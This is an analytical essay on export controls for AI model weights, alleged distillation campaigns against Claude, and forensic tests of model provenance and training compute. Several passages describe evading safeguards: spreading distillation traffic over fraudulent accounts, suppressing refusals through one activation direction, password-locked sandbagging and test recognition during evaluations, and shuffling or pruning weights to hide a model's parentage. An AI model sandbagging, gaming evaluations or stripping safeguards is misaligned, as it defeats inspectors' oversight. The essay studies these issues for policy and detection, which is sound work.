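Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate because a large model can't run without chips, although running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it needs about 2 TB of memory, or 25 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. The November 2026 rule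 on data centres applies above about 760 H100s, so it does very little to stop anyone from running Kimi K3, though it makes training a successor harder.

Washington could also restrict hosting. Bresnick (2026) reports in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that these data centres serve customers around the world. The government could tell American cloud companies to stop hosting the models. The EAR would be awkward to use for this because they don't cover published weights. A 2019 executive order on foreign information technology, which Harvard Law Review describes as designed for imports, looks like a better fit. Such a ban would reduce the models' commercial reach, but it would have little effect on a hostile intelligence service with its own servers.

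That leaves the period before publication, when one developer still holds the only copy. This is technically the best time to apply the control, although the law makes it hardest to do so then, at least in the United States.

### Is publishing weights protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Two cases from the 1990s tested how it applies to export controls on code.

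Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department treated encryption as a munition and told him he needed a licence, so he sued in 1995. Four years later a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him, two to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, and this one gave officials wide discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed almost no supervision by judges. The ruling is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

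Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code but required a licence for the programs in electronic form. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court also said that because code makes computers perform tasks, the government can regulate it under a more lenient test called intermediate scrutiny. A rule passes this test if it serves a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed.

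Both rulings depend on people reading source code, but nobody reads weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of human expression and so have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves. If courts accepted that claim, they would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and use the narrowest available means.

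Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the First Amendment question unsettled. That seems right, since no court has ruled on it. Rozenshtein has the better argument about the file itself, but a researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them is communicating something, and a judge might well give that some protection.

The government's best reply is that it would be restricting weights for what they do. Another Lawfare essay makes this argument for a law on models with dangerous capabilities, and notes that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is far more expressive than weights. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that a model's answers are not protected speech as such, because no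 protected speaker is behind them. In his view, they get the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

This reply is strongest when the law is narrow. If Congress required a licence to publish models that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, for example, the link between the restriction and the harm would be clear. A threshold based only on 10²⁶ training operations would be harder to defend, because it would also cover a very large model that only translates.

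Vagle's advice is to build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights, whether or not they turn out to be speech. The classic list comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review a refusal promptly, and the censor has to justify the refusal. The panel in Bernstein's case also objected to the lack of clear standards. BIS's ordinary procedures, with their two-month average wait, would do badly on this list, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic contained no standard at all. (Anthropic was selling access, though, so the letter did not stop it from publishing anything.)

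Even a lawful American scheme would bind only developers within US jurisdiction, so Z.ai could keep publishing its models. Stopping Americans from downloading its models would raise another free-speech problem, because the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive publications from abroad since 1965.

### How a student model learns from answers

Distillation does not require the weights to be published or leaked. For example, a rival might want its own model (the student) to repair software as well as the California laboratory's closed model (the teacher).

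The rival first collects many tasks, such as broken programs to repair. It sends them to the teacher through the API and saves the answers. It then throws out the bad answers, which is fairly easy with code because the rival can run the repaired programs. This leaves a set of tasks with good answers.

Next it trains the student to reproduce those answers one token at a time. The student reads the question and the answer so far, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program checks the probability that it gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the error to reduce is

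L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.6 to the error. Adjusting the student's weights until the probability is 0.5 cuts this to 0.7. After many such adjustments, the student gives answers much like the teacher's to both old and new questions. The student has its own architecture and weights, and the teacher's weights never left their server.

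A company that distils its own model can also use the teacher's probabilities for all the tokens the teacher didn't choose, which contain more information than the text alone. An outsider usually gets only the text, which is one reason outsiders want the reasoning the model writes out before its final answer. Twenty lines of working can teach a student a method, while the answer "42" alone teaches it very little. The outsider can also have the teacher score the student's own attempts and use the scores as rewards in further training.

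### The allegations

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025, when it said it had evidence against DeepSeek but published no counts. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

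In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, contains larger figures:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
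|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The periods differ, and Alibaba's overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the figures can't be added together.

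The campaigns were hard to stop partly because their traffic was spread over many accounts. From the figures in the June letter, Alibaba's traffic works out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, about what a busy office worker might send. On its peak day the figure was nearer 850, which is much easier to notice. Anthropic reports that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to another.

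Some companies apparently didn't need their own accounts to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts from firms that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept copies for training. An identity check at login would do little to stop the sale of transcripts, since the person who logged in may have been a genuine customer.

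Anthropic attributes the campaigns using internet addresses, payment details and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has long argued for export controls on China, so it has reasons to present the problem as large. But the claims are detailed, and other American developers have reported similar activity.

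The US government has backed the accusation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

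The advisory is less careful than one would expect from the agencies that wrote it. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The list can't be right as written. DeepSeek kept updating V3 that year, so the agencies may have combined several distillation campaigns into one.

The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Honest customers might also get these worse answers without knowing it. The recommendations aren't legally binding, and the advisory doesn't make distillation an export offence.

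American law also allowed companies to sell to some of the accused. In July OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to Taiwan Industry and Economy News' *Tens of Thousands of Fake Accounts Launch "Distillation Attacks"* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic refuses such customers under its own company policy.

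China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article about the June letter, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang wrote the article.

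The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, and Anthropic agrees. The dispute is over permission and fake accounts, which the ministry's reply mostly doesn't address. The ministry's charge of a double standard is more convincing. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models (Fortune, 2026).

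### How much carries over?

The number of exchanges measures a distiller's effort but is weak evidence of what it gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

The best public measurement of distillation comes from DeepSeek, one of the companies accused of using it to copy Claude. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, the company's own reasoning model. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a difficult American school mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. The same starting model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without a teacher model. Distillation can therefore transfer most of a teacher's skill in a narrow field, with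 far fewer examples than the campaigns against Claude allegedly collected. However, DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, while Claude now shows users only a summary of its reasoning.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers, which imitated its confident style, but the models hadn't picked up ChatGPT's knowledge and barely improved on tasks that the training answers didn't cover well.

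Anthropic reports a more worrying result from its own research, though it published no figures. It says a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the copied exchanges contained little about them, because general reasoning carries over. The two findings may be compatible, since today's student models start out far more capable than those of 2023 and may mainly need training to use the knowledge they already contain.

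Anthropic says a model's safeguards do not carry over to a student model trained on its answers. One reason is that classifiers like the one added to Fable 5 are separate programs on the developer's servers, so the student can't learn them by copying answers. The student could learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data included enough refusals, but a rival has little reason to keep them in the data.

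Safeguards on the teacher model can still limit what a student model learns. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber skills but gave up because the safeguards got in the way. It switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which it judged less protected. One developer's defences can therefore shift the problem to a competitor, which is the strongest argument for the agencies' advice to share information. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop distillation, and is probably right, given how many resellers there are. Making it slower and more expensive is a more realistic aim.

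Distillation also doesn't supply the chips to train a strong student, so Anthropic argues that it strengthens the case for chip controls. This is half right. Most of the compute goes into building a student good enough to benefit, and learning from the answers adds little. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, and its student used 100 billion weights for each token, the 6ND rule gives about 9 × 10²² operations. That is less than 1% of the training for a model that took 10²⁵ in total.

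The same calculation shows a weakness in the AI Diffusion Rule's 10% cut-off for training on another model's answers. Claude's answers came to under 1% for Alibaba's student model, so the rule would not have added Claude's training to the student's total, even if the answers had been ten times as long.

### A controlled file that never moves

The two routes can combine, as they may have with Kimi K3. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, and Moonshot has published K3's weights. If the allegation is true, anyone can now download some of Fable 5's capabilities through K3, although Fable 5's own weights never left Anthropic's control.

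An export control on Fable 5's weights would not have covered any of this, because nobody exported the weights. Moonshot made K3 abroad, and K3 would legally be a separate file even if a test could trace it to Fable 5. BIS could have restricted Moonshot's access to the answers only if it could treat hosted access, or the answers themselves, as an export.

Publication affects the control more directly than distillation does, because a US developer can end the control on its weights by releasing them. Distillation leaves the control in force but gradually makes it less valuable. If open models stay four to seven months behind, even perfect security would keep a model's hacking abilities exclusive for only about that long. That may be enough time to repair a lot of vulnerable software, as Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing were trying to do with Mythos, but it is not enough to keep a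 capability from an adversary willing to wait.

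## What can an inspector learn about training from finished weights?

Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3, so anyone can download the file and look for signs that the company trained the model on Fable 5's answers, as US agencies allege. An export-control officer might want the same file to find out how much compute went into the model. An inspector who has only the weights file, with no training records, access to the data centre or help from the developer, can read the model's size almost exactly and can often tell whether it descends from a known model. Establishing how much compute was used to train the model is much harder.

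### Reading the file

Developers often publish weights in a format called safetensors, which stores them in tables of numbers called tensors. Each file opens with a short header that lists the tensors' names, shapes and number formats. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads these headers over the internet without downloading the whole model.

The names and shapes of the tables reveal most of the architecture, such as the number of layers and their width. The inspector can also find the parameter count by adding up the number of weights in each table. For example, a table with 16,384 rows and 53,248 columns holds about 872 million weights. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026), a paper on running a large DeepSeek model on a laptop, reaches a total of 748.5 billion in this way. An earlier count came to 754.6 billion because it included 6.1 billion scale factors, which only help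 to decode weights stored in compressed form.

Someone who can only send questions to a model can still learn something about its size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures how well a model has memorised famous texts such as scripture and classic novels. The number of parameters limits how much a model can memorise, so the result gives a minimum size.

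Training compute depends on how many weights a model uses for each token, which can be fewer than the total. Of the DeepSeek model's weights, 543.6 billion belong to "experts", blocks of which the model uses only a few for each token. The number of experts used per token is usually in a separate settings file. If the model used a sixteenth of its expert weights for each token, it would use 34 billion of them, and if it used a thirty-second, 17 billion. An inspector without the settings file could run the model with several values and see which one lets it predict ordinary text best.

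An inspector may learn little about how the developer trained a model from the number format of one copy, because anyone can convert the file to a smaller format afterwards. This conversion, called quantisation, does not necessarily hide where the copy came from. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4.4-gigabyte quantised copy of a Mistral model with the original and got a similarity of 0.998 out of 1, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

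### The missing number

For training compute, the inspector can start from the same rule of thumb as before:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N counts only the parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeated text each time the developer uses it. The inspector can get N from the file, but D isn't in it.

Take a model that uses all of its 4 × 10¹¹ parameters for every token. The compute then depends entirely on D:

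| Training tokens (D) | Training compute (C) | File size at one byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 400 GB |
| 42 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 400 GB |
| 60 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 400 GB |

The files are the same size because training repeatedly changes the same 400 billion weights without adding any, and each file stores only their final values. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the developer could have exported the first model freely and would have needed a licence for the third, but an official comparing the two headers would have found no difference.

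The values of the weights carry some information about how much training a model has had. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared models that developers had built from the same base, and could detect differences in how much data the later training had used. But this measure is relative and needs the shared base model for comparison, so an inspector can't use it to calculate the number of training tokens from a single file.

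### Estimating compute from ability

More training generally makes a model better, so the inspector could try to estimate how much training a model had from its abilities. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a large database of AI models, describes a method. The researchers collect models whose training compute is known, plot their benchmark scores against it and fit an S-shaped curve for each benchmark. They then use the curves to estimate another model's training compute from its scores.

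Errors in estimates of training compute are large compared with the distance to a legal threshold. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes, with 90% confidence that the true figure is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31. The narrowest range is meant for models whose details are reported or can be worked out with little guesswork. Even then, an estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations gives a range of 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model could be above or below a threshold of 10²⁶.

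Much of the difficulty in estimating compute from performance comes from improvements in training methods. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as it has in the past, a developer whose methods are 16 months ahead needs only a quarter as much. The same fourfold gap separates the first and third models in the table. A high score could come from training on 60 trillion tokens with ordinary methods or on 15 trillion with very good ones. Epoch AI recommends fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency, but an inspector who has only the file doesn't know how efficient the training was.

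### What a capability test can establish

A model's abilities are worth testing for their own sake, since a government may care more about whether the model can design a cyberattack than about how many operations it took to train. A 400-gigabyte model would fill the memory of five 80-gigabyte H100 chips, so the inspector would need at least six to leave room for the working memory used in running it.

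The score depends heavily on how much effort the inspector allows the model. Suppose a model finds a working exploit in 5% of its attempts. A single attempt will probably make it look harmless. With 50 independent attempts and a program that checks each one, the chance that the same weights produce at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Time limits have a similar effect on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the reasoning models in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average during reinforcement learning. An inspector who cut such a model off after 2,000 tokens would mostly be grading unfinished work. Access to tools also affects the results, because a model that can run its code and read the error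 messages can correct mistakes it would otherwise leave in.

A harder problem is that a model may behave differently during testing. Some models can recognise a test from its artificial set-up. A developer could also train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks unless the prompt contains a secret password. An inspector without the password would see only the poor results, and any compute estimate based on those scores would be too low.

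An inspector who has the weights can retrain the model on examples of the task, which may bring out a hidden ability. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cites research showing that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses a request, so someone with the weights can suppress refusals. A working exploit shows that the model has the ability, but a failed attempt may only mean that it needed a better prompt, more attempts or better tools.

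### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and teachers

The 6ND rule works best for pre-training, in which the developer trains a model on a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing. Morrison and colleagues report that generation took 87% of the energy in the training stages specific to the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model.

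The share of compute used for reinforcement learning varies a lot between developers and has been rising. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts it at 3.75% of pre-training compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and reports that OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of total compute to devote to reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. These models are tiny, so the best share for a frontier model could be quite different.

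The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. Pre-training a model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters on 35 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If reinforcement learning adds 3.75% to that, the total is 8.7 × 10²⁵, which is below a threshold of 10²⁶. If reinforcement learning instead makes up 28% of all operations, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above it.

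A developer can use a great deal of compute to train a base model further, and the change can still look small to an inspector examining the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir build on earlier research which found that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback barely change the direction of a base model's weights.

The 6ND estimate leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written. Training on a token takes the same compute whether a person or a model wrote it, so 6ND treats both kinds alike. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million chip-hours to generate training data, compared with 1.5 million for all the final training runs. The chips were of different types, so the hours aren't directly comparable, but by the paper's estimates the two jobs used about the same amount of energy.

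The AI Diffusion Rule counted some of this compute and, in certain cases, the compute used to train the teacher model. To apply that rule, an inspector would have had to work out from the student model's weights that there was a teacher, which model it was, and how much compute it had used.

### Abandoned runs, place, date and chips

Most of the computing in an AI project may go to work other than training the finished weights. Developers try out data mixtures and settings, restart failed runs and train models they never release. For Olmo 3, this development work took 82.2% of the chip-hours, excluding those used to generate synthetic data.

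Large companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used company disclosures and estimates of training compute to calculate that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These are shares of spending rather than operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. If the same shares applied to operations, a final run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would imply a research programme of between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 3.8 × 10²⁶.

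Engineers learn from failed experiments, but the weights from those experiments are in another file or have been deleted. An inspector who examines only the finished weights can therefore miss knowledge that affects what the laboratory could build next.

An inspector can learn even less from the weights about where a model was trained. The numbers in the file would look the same whether the developer trained the model in Texas or Malaysia. A model that is unusually good at Portuguese may have a Brazilian or Portuguese developer, but that developer could have used chips in another country.

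The training date is slightly easier to infer, because a model that can describe an event in detail must have finished training after it happened. This sets only the earliest possible date, since a developer could train a model today on text that stops in 2024.

A file's number format can suggest which hardware was used, because only recent chips handle some formats well, but converting the file can create or remove this evidence. Different chips also round their sums slightly differently, which changes the final weights. To recognise those differences, the inspector would need to repeat the training on known chips, with the same data in the same order.

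Some details of training leave marks. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on identical data and could still tell them apart by their writing, even when they differed only in the optimiser's settings or the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a model's random starting weights give it a preference for certain tokens, and that this preference stays detectable throughout training. But an inspector needs something to compare a mark with to recognise it. A preference for certain tokens can link two versions of a model, but it doesn't reveal who trained them or for how long.

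### Traces of the training data

Language models memorise some of their training text, so the simplest test is to enter the first half of a document and see whether the model continues it word for word. A long, exact continuation of an obscure text is good evidence that the text, or a copy of it, was in the training data.

An inspector can use membership inference to look for weaker traces. The inspector measures the probability that the model assigns to a document and compares it with the probabilities for similar documents that can't have been in the training data. An unexpectedly high probability suggests that the developer trained on the document. Choosing comparison documents is difficult, because a formulaic press release is easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on it. A negative result is also weak evidence that a document wasn't used, because a model may retain almost nothing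 of a page that appeared once among trillions of training tokens.

Whole datasets can also leave a trace. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a classifier that learned to distinguish several public collections of web text. When given text written by models trained on those collections, it could identify the source collection surprisingly well. This helps an inspector if the developer used one of the known collections, but is less useful if a frontier developer mixed public, purchased and synthetic text in secret proportions.

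Inspectors should be especially careful when they use a language model to interpret the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* notes that the model could guess the right dataset based on which public datasets are popular, so the paper doesn't count a correct answer as evidence that the model understood the weights.

In principle, an inspector could use these tests to estimate D. If the inspector sampled random pages from a 50-trillion-token web archive and found that the developer had trained on 30% of them, that would suggest D was at least 15 trillion tokens. But the test would have to detect pages that appeared only once in the training data, which is the hardest case, and it would still not count private data or repeated passes over the same text.

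### Does the model descend from another?

Inspectors can draw much more reliable conclusions when they can compare two models. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two sets of weights were trained from the same random starting point, as they would be if one developer had fine-tuned the other's model.

Each layer of a language model has thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results feed into the next step. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. If two developers start from different random weights, there is therefore no reason to expect similar units in the same positions in their models.

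The test pairs every unit in a layer of the first model with the most similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that fit best overall. It then calculates a rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and d is the difference between the positions of two paired units. If one model descends from the other, each unit pairs with the unit in the same position, so every d is close to 0 and r is close to 1. For unrelated models, the pairs are random and r is close to 0. The researchers convert r into a p-value, the probability of a match this strong occurring by chance, and combine the results from all the layers.

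Researchers compared 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. Their test found all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰. An inspector can set the false-alarm rate by choosing the p-value cut-off. A cut-off of 0.01 will wrongly flag about one unrelated pair in a hundred. The test also worked after a lot of further training. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount in Llama 2's original training.

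Zhu and colleagues used the method to show that the Mistral model leaked in January 2024 was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. But the test can't distinguish a model derived from another from one that merely shares an origin with it. For example, two models fine-tuned separately from Llama 2 would give a positive result.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare answers instead of weights, so their test also works through an API. They give both models the same T prompts and count how often the next token is the same:

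μ = (number of matching tokens) / T

Since any two competent models agree fairly often, the researchers also measure how often the suspect agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. They conclude that the suspect descends from the candidate only if μ is significantly higher than the suspect's agreement with every control.

On two collections totalling more than 600 models, each with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the real links, and 90–95% of the links it reported were real. Up to one in ten reported links was therefore wrong, which is too many to justify a penalty without other evidence. The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of control models. With only four, picked at random from the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported links were real.

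With more prompts, the test found more links but also more false ones, because it began to link models that merely resembled each other. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for models that may have several ancestors. The method returns a set of likely ancestors and limits the chance that a true one is missing.

A third test uses the order of a model's training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. It relies on models memorizing later texts slightly better than earlier ones. They take texts from the original model's training data, measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and calculate the rank correlation between those probabilities and the training order. If the original developer shuffled the data, an independently trained model should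 show no correlation.

The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but the tester can compensate by using many texts. For a correlation ρ over n texts, the strength of the evidence is roughly ρ√n standard deviations. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore only 1 standard deviation with 10,000 texts, which could easily be chance, but 10 standard deviations with a million texts, which is too large to plausibly attribute to chance.

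The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. For one OLMo model, the test still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ after 544 billion further tokens of training. They also found an apparent error in the public record. A Pythia model that researchers often use was supposedly trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but its pattern of memorization matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

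In that last result, a model's behaviour contradicted its documentation. The test was possible only because the developers had published their training data in order. Most companies keep this secret, so an inspector who has only the weights file can't run the test.

### A disputed case, and how to hide a parent

In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied the claim. The group had measured how widely the attention weights were spread in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Correlations between unrelated models are usually between 0.3 and 0.7, according to Bin Adil and Aamir.

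The Pangu figure was a good reason to investigate, but later work indicates that it was not enough to settle the matter. Chen and colleagues tested a measure of the same kind on other models. With a cut-off of 0.92, they found that scores for independently developed models overlapped substantially with scores for different-sized models from the same series. Their own measure, which uses the overall size of the weights in each layer, separated those groups better across more than 110 pairs.

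Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reduces the risk of a false accusation by combining four kinds of evidence and giving no verdict in doubtful cases. In a test, it identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with models that were not the parent. The test was small, so the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. The tool can also work out how much each model contributed to a merged model, which is made by averaging the weights of several others. In one case it recovered the proportions to within about 0.01.

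The easiest way to hide a model's origin is to shuffle its hidden units, which defeats Zhu and colleagues' first test without reducing the model's quality. They designed another test that still works after shuffling. In many models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who moves the unit has to move both sets together. The test pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related.

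They also retrained one block of a model from scratch at double its original width, and repeated this for each of the 32 layers. The test recognised the model every time. But they replaced only one block at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would still recognise the model if a well-funded thief replaced every block.

Pruning, which removes part of a model to make it smaller, defeats some simpler tests but not every test. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a direct comparison of weights showed almost no similarity between Llama 2 7B and its pruned descendants. Zhu and colleagues' second test could still match up layers in models pruned from Llama 2.

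Nikolić and colleagues did not try their test against people who knew about it and were trying to evade it. Three of the models that came closest to escaping Kuditipudi and colleagues' test had become much worse at predicting ordinary text in the process. A thief with a state's skill and computing power could probably do better, so a match is much stronger evidence than the lack of one.

### Looking for a teacher

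If Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, no test that compares weights would detect it. A distilled student model starts training from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of its teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation invisible to any such analysis.

A student model's answers may reveal that it was trained on another model's outputs, but the simplest clue, how the model identifies itself, is unreliable. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. It could have picked that up from Claude's answers or from the many pages of AI-written text on the web.

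More careful tests need more than the student model's weights. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that detecting a teacher is quite difficult from the finished model alone, and easier with a version of the model from before the suspected distillation. For K3, Moonshot would probably have to supply that version.

In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) train two groups of small comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning and the other only on reference answers. They then check which group the suspect model resembles when it predicts the teacher's reasoning. The test identified all the distilled models at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but they tried it with only one teacher and one type of student. To run it on K3, an inspector would need Fable 5's full reasoning, which Anthropic does not show to users.

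The teacher's owner can also watermark everything the model writes by giving it a slight statistical preference for certain words. *TextSeal* (2026) reports an experiment in which a student learned from a teacher's watermarked solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. All three watermarks tested could be detected in the student, and none noticeably affected how much it learned. An inspector could look for such a mark in K3, but only if Anthropic had put it in Fable 5's answers before Moonshot collected them.

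## Can monitoring weights replace monitoring training?

An inspector would probably need evidence from the time of training, as well as Kimi K3's weights, to find out whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's answers. BIS had a similar problem in 2025 because it defined the weights it wanted to control by how developers made them.

### A file defined by its history

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Nobody can measure the number of training operations from a weights file, so an official who wanted to classify one had to know about the training. Many other export controls depend on something an official can measure. For example, a laboratory can test how fast a seized chip runs and compare the result with the control list.

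Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compares AI training with uranium enrichment. The same type of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long it runs and how operators set it up. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but there is no equivalent test for a weights file.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also made other parts of the control depend on a model's training history, including its provisions on synthetic data, derived models and foreign-made weights. Even the exemption based on benchmark scores depended on training, because BIS converted the best open model's ability into a number of training operations. Officials would have relied largely on the exporter's own figures.

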